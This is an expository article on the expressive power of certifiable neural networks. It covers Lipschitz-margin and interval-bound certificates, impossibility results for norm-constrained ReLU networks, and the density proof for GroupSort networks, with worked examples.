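# Expressive power of certifiable neural networks: universal approximation theorems and their limits

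## Certificates, network classes and the approximation question

A certifiable neural network is a classifier for which a calculation that takes little compute can prove that small changes to an input will not alter its answer. Researchers became interested in such networks after two groups independently discovered, in 2013 and 2014, that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can make a trained classifier get it wrong.

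Certifiable networks have so far been less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, ordinary networks classified more than 95% of test images correctly in 2019, while the network with the best certified result at a common perturbation size reached 49.49% (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*). The demand for a proof may rule out good classifiers, or good certifiable classifiers may exist that training fails to find. Approximation theory, the study of which functions a given family can come close to, bears directly on the first possibility.

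Each layer of these networks multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function. A ReLU network uses the activation ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer usually omits the activation and outputs one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

Whether a perturbation is "small" depends on how its size is measured, and two norms are common. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 28 × 28 image gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ norm 0.1 and ℓ2 norm 2.8, so a radius is meaningful only when its norm is specified.

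### Robust and proved robust

A classifier is robust at an input, for a radius ε, if it gives the same answer for every input within distance ε. A failed attack does not prove robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network classifies a handwritten eight. A strong attack, which follows the gradient for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, found no perturbation of ℓ∞ norm 0.1 that changed the answer. Exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

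A complete verifier either proves robustness at a given radius or returns a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and complete verifiers scale badly. Certificates that are faster to compute are sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but they can fail to prove robustness at inputs where the classifier is robust.

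Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Heavy data augmentation might produce a robust network whose robustness nobody can prove. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but the certificates are worthless if those distances are tiny.

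A certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is correct, since a network can provably give the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood of an image. The usual score is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that the answer stays constant within the chosen radius.

### A certificate from the margin

The first certificate that takes little compute uses a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A function F is K-Lipschitz if ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K. The output of a 1-Lipschitz function never changes by more than its input does.

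Suppose F maps an image to a vector of class scores and is K-Lipschitz, with the ℓ2 norm on both sides. Let y be the winning class and let the margin M be the gap between its score and the runner-up's. For a perturbation δ to change the answer, some other class j has to catch up, so the difference F_y − F_j has to fall by at least M. That difference is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This second vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the difference changes by at most √2·K·‖δ‖. The answer is therefore constant as long as

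‖δ‖ < M / (√2·K).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used to certify large networks in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If the scores are 3.0, 1.6 and 0.2, the margin is 1.4, and with K = 1 the radius is about 0.99. If the best available bound is K = 10, the radius drops to about 0.099.

The factor √2 applies when distances are measured in the ℓ2 norm. If the ℓ∞ norm is used for both inputs and outputs, a perturbation δ can lower the top score by K·‖δ‖ and raise another score by the same amount, so the radius is M/(2K), or 0.7 in the example with K = 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019), an influential paper, gives the ℓ∞ condition as M > Kε/2, which is too weak. The correct condition is M > 2Kε. For example, if a one-dimensional input x > 0 has the scores x and −x, then K = 1 and the margin is 2x,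 but the scores tie once the input has moved by x. For a two-class problem where the sign of a single score decides the class, the radius is |F(x)|/K.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness by itself, since multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin M and the Lipschitz constant K by ten. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

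The certificate therefore depends on knowing a good K. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard in general, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes, so practitioners use the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. ReLU has constant 1, and the constant of a weight matrix W is its operator norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Multiplying the operator norms of all the layers gives a valid K, provided that no computed norm is below its true value. Brau and colleagues warn that the standard iterative method for computing the ℓ2 operator norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early inflates the radius.

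The product can be a very loose bound. A network that copies a number x into two neurons and then subtracts one from the other always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But each of its two matrices has ℓ2 operator norm √2, so the product is 2. For a conventionally trained digit classifier, the product was about 40 times as large as the steepest slope Tsuzuku and colleagues could find.

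The usual remedy is to build the bound into the architecture. In a norm-constrained network, every weight matrix has operator norm at most 1 (in whichever norm the certificate uses), so the network is 1-Lipschitz whatever weights training produces. Computing the certificate then takes one evaluation of the network. However, the constraint excludes many networks, and those that remain may represent fewer functions than one would like.

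### A certificate from intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes a different route and suits the ℓ∞ norm, because the inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of an image form a box, with one interval per pixel. IBP passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network using a few rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- λ·[a, b] = [λa, λb] for λ ≥ 0
- −[a, b] = [−b, −a]
- ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

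For a neuron that computes ReLU(2u − 3v + 1), with u in [0, 1] and v in [0, 2], the rules give [0, 2] for the first term and [−6, 0] for the second, so the sum, including the constant 1, lies in [−5, 3] and the output in [0, 3]. If the lower bound on the winning score exceeds the upper bound on every other score, the network gives the same answer on the whole box. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

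In that example the bounds are exact. Precision goes missing when two quantities depend on the same input, since an interval holds no information about how they move together. The expression x − x is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] the rules give

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1].

IBP allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0. This is the copying network again, and both certificates fail on it for much the same reason, since each works layer by layer and the cancellation happens across layers. Such errors accumulate in a deep network, and IBP bounds on a conventionally trained network are often too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues found that training against the IBP bounds can make them tight.

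IBP is the crudest convex relaxation. A convex relaxation replaces the set of values that the neurons can reach with a convex set that contains it, and bounds the output over this larger set. IBP uses boxes, while tighter relaxations keep some of the linear relations between neurons and require more computation.

### What the classical theorem leaves out

That neural networks can represent more or less anything is an old result. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

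G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + θ_N),

where σ is any continuous function that tends to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. For every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, some such sum satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any non-decreasing σ that rises from 0 to 1, continuous or not. Their result covers ReLU networks too, because one of the functions they allow, a ramp that climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1).

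The classical theorem is already enough to produce robust classifiers. Suppose ideal continuous score functions have a margin above 2ε throughout a ball around each input of interest. A network whose scores all lie within ε of the ideal ones assigns a single class throughout each ball, so it is robust. A complete verifier with unlimited time could prove this robustness, and Baader and colleagues concede that the classical theorem suffices in that case.

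Cybenko's theorem does not provide an easily computed certificate, because it places no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights, and approximating a function's values closely does not limit the approximation's slope. For example, adding 0.01·sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can add 100 to its slope. Anil and colleagues point out that the classical constructions typically have large Lipschitz constants, and a radius certified from the Lipschitz constant is inversely proportional to that constant.

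*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) proves that, on any bounded set, one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that are themselves L-Lipschitz can approximate every L-Lipschitz function to within any chosen error. The proof shrinks the target slightly to leave slack in its slope, smooths it, and then approximates the values and partial derivatives together, closely enough that the error in the derivatives fits inside the slack. L bounds the network's true Lipschitz constant, but the theorem does not bound the product of the layer norms. It also gives no way to verify from the weights, with little computation, that the slope is small.

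Interval analysis has the same difficulty. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that exactly compute the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays at 0 after that. On the input interval [0, 1], IBP returns the correct range [0, 1] for one network and [0, 3/2] for the other. Because both networks compute the same function, a theorem about functions alone cannot distinguish them. Certifiability depends on the weights, so an approximation theorem for certifiable networks has to constrain both the function and the interval calculation.

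### Existence, size and search

Whether certifiable networks are expressive enough involves three questions that people often conflate: whether a certifiable network close to the desired function exists, how large it must be, and whether anyone can find it.

A density theorem shows that a class of networks contains, for every function in some target class, a network that approximates it to within any given error. A counterexample is a function that the class cannot approximate arbitrarily well. Anil and colleagues proved a density theorem for norm-constrained networks with GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in groups, and Baader and colleagues proved one for ReLU networks under IBP. Neither theorem implies that the network is of a practical size. Cybenko acknowledged the same gap in 1989, writing that he had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most approximation problems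 would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

An explicit construction gives an upper bound on the network size needed, and a counting argument can give a lower bound by showing that smaller networks cannot produce enough different functions to get near all the targets. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) gives a lower bound of this second kind for networks with q inputs, width w and depth L, where L grows like the square of log w. It shows that the worst-case error over functions with bounded values and slopes eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of (w²L)^(−1/q). Since w²L is roughly the number of weights, halving (w²L)^(−1/q) with ten inputs takes about a thousand times as many weights.

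Finding a suitable network is a computational problem. Complexity theory can show that it is hard in the worst case, but this may not matter for photographs. Training experiments use the data people care about, but their failures are hard to interpret. A run that reaches high certified accuracy proves that a network of that size can do so. If a run falls short, there may be no such network, it may need more neurons, or the optimiser may have failed to find it. After proving their universal approximation theorem for ordinary networks, Hornik and colleagues attributed any failure to inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not fully determine.

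## Why ReLU networks with bounded weights cannot represent some simple functions

No layer of a norm-constrained network can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. But ReLU often reduces that distance because it sends every negative number to zero. The constraint prevents later layers from amplifying what remains, so they cannot restore any slope lost this way.

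The absolute value function |x| is the standard example. It is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it with two hidden neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). In the ℓ2 norm, both have operator norm √2. In the ℓ∞ norm, where the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, they have norms 1 and 2. The product is 2 in both norms, twice the Lipschitz constant of |x|, which is 1. Shrinking the weights until the product is 1 makes the network compute |x|/2 instead.

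### The ℓ∞ constraint

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that under the ℓ∞ constraint no ReLU network does better, whatever its width or depth. Their proof tracks a quantity called intrinsic variability through the layers. For a piecewise linear function of one variable, this is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at all the kinks, plus the absolute slopes at the far left and far right. It equals 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for the line y = x and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|.

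A piecewise-linear function's score is the sum of the absolute changes in its slope, plus the absolute values of its slopes at the two ends. The input x has a score of 2, and |x| has a score of 4. If the absolute weights in a neuron's row add up to at most 1, its weighted sum cannot score higher than its highest-scoring input. ReLU cannot raise the score either. Where a graph dips below zero and comes back, its slope goes from some −a to some +b, a total change of at least a + b, and ReLU flattens the dip so that the change is exactly a + b. Where a graph stays below zero all the way out to one end, ReLU creates a kink no larger than the total of the end slope and slope changes it removes. So no neuron scores above 2, and if the product of the norms is k instead of 1, the output scores at most 2k. Representing |x| therefore requires k ≥ 2.

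ℓ∞-constrained ReLU networks also cannot approximate |x| to arbitrary accuracy. The theorem implies that every such network f satisfies f(−1) + f(1) − 2f(0) ≤ 1, while for |x| this expression equals 2. The network must therefore be off by at least 1/4 at one of the three points. A network with two hidden neurons can represent |x|/2 + 1/4, whose maximum error on [−1, 1] is exactly 1/4, so larger networks cannot do better.

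Functions with more turns require larger norm products. A zigzag with slopes ±1 and n turns has a score of 2n + 2, so any network that represents it has a norm product of at least n + 1. With nine turns, the certified radius is at most a tenth of what the function's true Lipschitz constant would justify. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon et al., 2023) uses the same argument to show that for any number of inputs there are 1-Lipschitz functions that ℓ∞-constrained ReLU networks cannot approximate.

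Huster and colleagues suspected that this limitation was hurting real classifiers. They found that 95% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, lie at least 4.06 in ℓ2 distance from the nearest image of a different digit. So some Lipschitz function certifies those images at a radius of about 2, although the one they construct from distances to the data would probably generalise poorly. The networks they trained with a penalty on the norm product fell far short of this. Increasing the penalty eventually stopped improving the certificates on both training and test images, and adding layers helped little. This is underfitting, and either the network class or the optimiser could be the cause.

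The limitation comes from multiplying norms layer by layer, not from ReLU networks themselves. In the network for |x|, the two hidden neurons are never positive at the same time, but the product of norms includes the case where both are active. Huster and colleagues show that bounding the two layers jointly gives the correct value of 1. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* introduces a modified norm product that excludes such impossible combinations. For a similar two-neuron function composed with itself m times, the modified product gives the exact bound of 1, while the ordinary product gives 2^m.

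Results from unconstrained training support the same conclusion. *ExLipBaB* (2026) reports the exact Lipschitz constants of networks trained on |x| from 20 random starting points. Most of the ReLU networks had a constant very close to 1, but the layerwise product overestimated it by almost 200% on average. The overestimate was 60% for GroupSort networks.

### Following the gradient backwards

In the ℓ2 norm, the limitation instead concerns functions whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. These functions matter for certification. In a two-class problem, the largest radius that can be certified at an input is the input's distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that this distance, as a function of the input, has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. If a 1-Lipschitz score rises more slowly than the distance does, the certificate underestimates the distance.

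Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that a network with bounded weights and a common activation can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear up to a constant term. Their Theorem 1 applies to networks with one output, weight matrices of ℓ2 operator norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz, such as ReLU, the sigmoid or tanh.

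The proof follows the gradient from the output back to the input, as backpropagation does. It starts as the last weight matrix, which is a single row w of length at most 1. Going back through the activation φ multiplies each entry w_i by φ′(z_i), the slope of φ at the neuron's current value z_i, and this slope lies between 0 and 1. Going back through the preceding weight matrix cannot lengthen the vector either. The length therefore starts at 1 or less and never grows, so if it is 1 at the input, it was 1 at every step. Comparing the squared lengths before and after the last activation gives

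Σ w_i² (1 − φ′(z_i)²) = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each neuron either has w_i = 0 and does not affect the output, or has an activation slope of 1 at almost every input. In the second case the activation only adds a constant; such a ReLU neuron is always on and passes its value through unchanged. The last activation therefore adds no nonlinearity, and the two weight matrices on either side of it combine into one. Repeating this argument on the shortened network reduces the whole network to a single linear layer.

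No ℓ2-constrained ReLU network equals |x|, because |x| has slope ±1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear. For the same reason, no such network equals the distance to a curved decision boundary. Neumayer and colleagues sharpened the result by showing that, for every ℓp norm with p > 1, a norm-constrained ReLU network has at most one linear region where its slope reaches 1 in magnitude, whereas |x| has two.

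Theorem 1 is about exact representation, and for seven years nobody knew whether ℓ2-constrained ReLU networks could approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) proved that they can, on any bounded set and for any number of outputs, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which does not rule out a network with slopes of 0.99, and such a network can be very close to |x|. Goujon's result does not bound the width or depth required, and it does not address training.

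Goujon's construction rotates the coordinates, which preserves the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, a rotation by 45 degrees has operator norm √2, and the impossibility result for that norm stands. Huster and colleagues claimed that their result also holds for ℓ2 because ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞. This inequality is false for the column (1, 1), which has ℓ2 norm √2 and ℓ∞ norm 1. Even if the inequality were true, the ℓ2 constraint would admit more networks than the ℓ∞ constraint, so the impossibility result would not carry over.

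### Layers that keep the gradient's length

Anil and colleagues concluded from Theorem 1 that every layer should leave the length of the backpropagated gradient unchanged, a design rule they call gradient norm preservation. The rule constrains both the activations and the weights.

Their Theorem 2 states that if an ℓ2-constrained network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the ℓ2 operator norm. A gradient that keeps its full length can only point along directions with singular value 1. The other directions do not influence the output, so raising their singular values to 1 does not change the function.

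These matrices are called orthonormal because their rows or columns (whichever are fewer) are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Anil and colleagues trained with them from then on. In a comparison, orthonormal weights gave better approximations and converged in fewer steps than spectral normalisation, which limits only the largest singular value.

"Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" uses GroupSort as the activation. Sorting only reorders a vector's entries, so it preserves length, and Theorem 1 does not apply because each output depends on several entries rather than one. MaxMin, the version that sorts pairs, can represent |x| with one hidden layer. The first weight matrix maps x to x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts them, and the second subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have ℓ2 norm 1. The paper's density theorem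 for GroupSort networks covers every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, though under constraints based on the ℓ∞ norm.

One experiment tested how much the activation matters by training networks to approximate a cone in many dimensions. The training objective was the output at the origin minus the average output on the unit sphere around it. No 1-Lipschitz function can score above 1, and the cone −‖x‖ scores exactly 1. The table gives the scores of ℓ2-constrained networks. Maxout keeps only the largest value in each group, and FullSort sorts the whole layer as one group.

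| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ReLU networks scored poorly even for these small depths. A lemma of Neumayer and colleagues implies that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot score above 0.5 at any width, and the deeper networks hardly improved on that. However, the scores show what training found at a fixed size, not the best each activation can achieve. A stack of MaxMin layers can perform a full sort, so MaxMin and FullSort networks can represent the same functions if depth is unrestricted, yet MaxMin scored 0.72 and FullSort scored 1.00. By Goujon's theorem, ReLU networks can also score arbitrarily close to 1.

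A low score also reflects errors in shape, which multiplying the output by a constant does not correct. When Anil and colleagues trained networks on three cones in the plane, those with ReLU and similar activations distorted the shape of the function.

A cone needs slope 1 everywhere, but a digit classifier may not. Anil and colleagues therefore trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights, scaled so that the guaranteed Lipschitz constant was 10. At the training images, the ReLU network's steepest slope was closer to 8, while the GroupSort network's was close to 10. More of the ReLU network's neurons also stayed positive, which maintained its slope. With the tightest constraints, about 10% of its neurons were positive for every training image, so they acted linearly on those images. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear how this affects what the network can represent.

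The choice between ReLU and MaxMin had little effect on plain accuracy. With orthonormal weights, the test error on MNIST was 1.54% for ReLU and 1.25% for MaxMin. Under the ℓ∞ constraint, where ReLU provably cannot approximate |x|, the errors were 2.25% and 2.28%. These figures do not measure robustness, and Anil and colleagues searched over Lipschitz constants up to 100, so a ReLU network could lose much of its slope and still have enough to classify the digits. When they trained for large certified margins in the ℓ∞ norm, MaxMin networks were more accurate and had larger margins than ReLU networks.

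### Learnable spline activations

Besides sorting, an activation that acts on single neurons can preserve the gradient's length if it can decrease as well as increase, as the absolute value does. Theorem 1 does not rule this out because it assumes an activation that never decreases. Neumayer and colleagues studied linear splines, continuous functions made of straight pieces. Each neuron learns the positions and slopes of its own pieces, with every slope kept between −1 and 1.

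For any ℓp constraint on the weights, networks with three-piece linear spline activations can approximate everything that networks with any other 1-Lipschitz activations acting on single neurons can. The main step of the proof shows that every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable is a composition of 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear functions with at most three pieces each. Several simple activations in a row, joined by identity matrices, can therefore replace a complicated one, though this adds layers.

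The comparison between splines and GroupSort depends on the norm. Under the ℓ2 constraint, spline networks can approximate at least as much as GroupSort networks, because MaxMin is equivalent to multiplying a pair of values by an orthogonal matrix, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and applying the matrix again. Under the ℓ∞ constraint, GroupSort networks can approximate at least as much as spline networks, because they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Splines are the most expressive activations that act on single neurons, but this does not imply universal approximation, and Neumayer and colleagues left that question open. Goujon's theorem resolves it for ℓ2, because ReLU is itself a spline with two pieces, but not for the other norms.

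Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, give an example that needs the third piece, an N-function that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and rises again. They proved that no ℓ2-constrained network with a two-piece activation, or with MaxMin, equals this function on the whole real line. MaxMin networks can still approximate it on the interval from −3 to 3. This follows from Goujon's theorem, because MaxMin applied to x and 0 returns ReLU(x) as the larger value, so MaxMin networks can do whatever ReLU networks can. Prach and Lampert concluded that even approximation seemed impossible on that interval after MaxMin networks failed to fit the function in their experiment, but those networks, with three layers of width 40, were too small or badly trained.

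Splines with many free parameters are hard to train, and Prach and Lampert note that earlier work needed three different learning rates and auxiliary loss terms. Their activation fixes the slopes at 1, −1 and 1 and learns only the two turning points. Networks that use it can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable with finitely many straight pieces, but the activation is still sensitive to its starting values. In one CIFAR-10 network, initializing it as the identity instead of as an imitation of MaxMin lowered certified accuracy from 60.7% to 51.2%.

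Using the better initialization, Prach and Lampert compared the N-activation with MaxMin on three image datasets and three types of constrained layer, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Certified accuracy rose in seven of the nine settings, but the changes ranged only from −0.6 to +0.9 percentage points. They suggest that 1-Lipschitz networks may have other fundamental restrictions, and that the missing expressiveness matters little in practice.

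## The proof that GroupSort networks approximate every Lipschitz function

The density theorem for GroupSort networks covers functions that ℓ∞-constrained ReLU networks cannot approximate, such as |x|. Anil and colleagues believed it was the first universal approximation theorem for norm-constrained networks. The proof relies on the ability of GroupSort networks to take the maximum or minimum of two functions without increasing any norm.

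### Sorting as an activation

GroupSort works on consecutive groups of equal size. The direction of sorting does not matter as long as it is fixed, and here the largest value comes first. For a single pair,

MaxMin(u, v) = (max(u, v), min(u, v)).

For the values (1, 4, −2, 3), MaxMin returns (4, 1, 3, −2), while FullSort, which sorts the whole layer, returns (4, 3, 1, −2).

If no two values in a group are equal, a small enough change to the input does not alter their order, so GroupSort acts as a fixed permutation near that input. Backpropagation applies the inverse permutation to the gradient, which preserves the gradient's ℓp norm for every p.

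GroupSort is also 1-Lipschitz. As the input moves in a straight line from one vector to another, the order of its values changes at finitely many points, and between those points the output moves exactly as far as the input. The output's path is therefore as long as the input's, so the distance between the two outputs is at most the distance between the two inputs. It can be smaller, since MaxMin sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). MaxMin folds the plane along the line u = v, which makes it nonlinear without shrinking any gradient.

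To compute |x| under the ℓ∞ constraint, a network can map x to (x, −x), apply MaxMin to get (|x|, −|x|), and keep the first entry. The weight matrices are the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 0). The absolute values in each row of both matrices sum to 1, so the product of the norms is 1, half of what a ReLU network needs. Huster and colleagues' impossibility proof does not apply, because their measure is 2 for both x and −x but 4 for the maximum of the two.

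A stack of MaxMin layers can perform a full sort, and FullSort can also imitate MaxMin, without extra layers. If all values lie between −1 and 1, adding 10 to the first pair keeps it ahead of the second pair when the whole layer is sorted. For example, (0.2, 0.7, −0.4, 0.1) becomes (10.2, 10.7, −0.4, 0.1), which FullSort turns into (10.7, 10.2, 0.1, −0.4). Subtracting 10 from the first pair then gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4), the output of MaxMin. The additions and subtractions go into the biases, so no weight matrix changes.

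### A lemma about maxima and minima

A set of functions is a lattice if it contains the pointwise maximum max(f, g) and minimum min(f, g) of any two of its functions f and g. The maximum or minimum of two 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz, but their sum can have a slope of 2.

The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions, has a version for lattices. Anil and colleagues adapted this version to 1-Lipschitz functions and called the result the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The theorem applies to a compact space X with at least two points and a distance d. X is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. In ordinary n-dimensional space, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones.

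Let L be a lattice of 1-Lipschitz functions from X to the real numbers. Suppose that for any two distinct points x and y, and any two values a and b with |a − b| ≤ d(x, y), some function in L equals a at x and b at y. Then L is dense, meaning that for every 1-Lipschitz function f on X and every ε > 0, L contains a function that differs from f by less than ε at every point.

The classical lattice theorem requires L to match every pair of values. Brau and colleagues point out that the limit on a and b distinguishes the restricted version. Without this limit, no set of 1-Lipschitz functions could qualify, because a 1-Lipschitz function cannot change by 5 between two points at distance 1.

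The proof builds the approximation from functions that are right at only two points each:

1. **Match pairs of points.** Fix a point x. For every other point y, L contains a function h_y that equals f at both x and y. The condition on L guarantees this, since |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y).
2. **Take a minimum.** Elsewhere h_y may be far above f. Let V_y be the set of points where h_y < f + ε. This set is open because both functions are continuous, and it contains x and y. The sets V_y together cover X, so finitely many of them do. Let H_x be the minimum of the corresponding functions h_y. Every point lies in at least one of the chosen sets, so H_x < f + ε everywhere. Also, H_x still equals f at x, because every h_y does.
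3. **Take a maximum.** H_x may still be far below f away from x. Let U_x be the open set where H_x > f − ε, which contains x. Now let x vary. The sets U_x cover X, so again finitely many of them do. Let G be the maximum of the corresponding functions H_x. Then G > f − ε everywhere, and G < f + ε because every H_x satisfies that bound.

L is a lattice, so it contains each H_x and therefore G, which is the required approximation.

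Anil and colleagues describe the lemma as an "if and only if", but they prove only one direction, and the other is false. Goujon proved that ℓ2-constrained ReLU networks are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions. These networks do not form a lattice, because they can represent x and −x but not their maximum, |x|.

### From the lemma to networks

The density theorem for GroupSort, Theorem 3 of *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, allows any ℓp norm on the inputs but measures everything after the first layer in the ℓ∞ norm. The first weight matrix therefore needs a mixed norm:

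‖W‖_{p,∞} = the largest value of ‖Wx‖_∞ over all x with ‖x‖_p = 1.

For p = 2 this is the Euclidean length of the longest row, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute row sum.

Let X be a closed and bounded set of inputs, with distances measured in the ℓp norm. Consider fully connected MaxMin networks with one output, whose first weight matrix satisfies ‖W₁‖_{p,∞} = 1 and whose other weight matrices satisfy ‖W‖_∞ = 1. By the theorem, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on X to within any chosen error. Multiplying the output by K extends the result to K-Lipschitz functions.

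Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, restate the condition with norms of at most 1, which simplifies the proof. With a single input and a norm of exactly 1, a one-layer network has slope 1 or −1, so it cannot pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1/2). Adding a hidden layer solves this, but if the norm can be less than 1, the one-layer network can have the required slope of 1/2.

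All these networks are 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs are ℓp distance D apart, the first matrix produces vectors whose corresponding coordinates differ by at most D. Sorting does not increase the largest difference, and neither does any later matrix, so the outputs also differ by at most D. We still need to check the two conditions of the lemma.

A single layer can match two admissible values. For p = 2, the function w·z + c, with

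w = (a − b)(x − y)/‖x − y‖² and c = b − w·y,

equals a at x and b at y. The length of w is |a − b|/‖x − y‖, which is at most 1 by assumption. For example, to get the value 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (3, 4), two points at distance 5, the weights are (0.48, 0.64), a vector of length 0.8. For p = ∞, it is enough to put all the weight on the coordinate in which the two points differ most.

To verify the lattice condition, we run two networks that compute f and g side by side as one combined network. Its first matrix stacks the first matrix of f on top of that of g, so both halves read the same input. Each later matrix has the corresponding matrices of f and g as diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, so the halves do not interact. The mixed norm and the ℓ∞ norm both depend only on the row with the largest norm, and combining the matrices in these ways does not increase the norm of any row. One more MaxMin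 layer sorts the two resulting values, f(x) and g(x), and a final row (1, 0) or (0, 1) selects the maximum or the minimum.

If one network is shallower, extra layers with identity matrices can bring it to the same depth, because sorting a pair that is already sorted changes nothing. The networks therefore satisfy both conditions, and the theorem follows from the lemma. Anil and colleagues note that the proof would also work under these norms with maxout, which keeps only the largest value in each group, instead of sorting.

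The restriction to a bounded set is necessary. A MaxMin network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so it cannot closely approximate the 1-Lipschitz function sin(x) on the whole real line. The restriction does not affect image classifiers, because pixel values lie in a fixed range.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Consider points (u, v) in the plane, and suppose that the class is positive if u and v have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. The decision boundary consists of the two axes. A point's distance to the nearer axis is min(|u|, |v|) in every ℓp norm, so the ideal score is this distance with a plus or minus sign in front. The following formula gives exactly that:

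F(u, v) = max( min(u, v), min(−u, −v) ).

At (3, 1) the two minima are 1 and −3, so F = 1. At (3, −1) they are −1 and −3, so F = −1. Both points are at distance 1 from the horizontal axis.

A MaxMin network with two hidden layers computes F as follows:

| Step | Values | At (3, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First matrix | u, v, −u, −v | 3, −1, −3, 1 |
| MaxMin | larger and smaller of u, v; larger and smaller of −u, −v | 3, −1, 1, −3 |
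| Second matrix | the two smaller values | −1, −3 |
| MaxMin | larger and smaller of these | −1, −3 |
| Third matrix | the larger one | −1 |

Every row of every matrix has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so the network meets the theorem's constraints for every p. The certified radius is |F|, which here equals the true distance to the boundary at every point.

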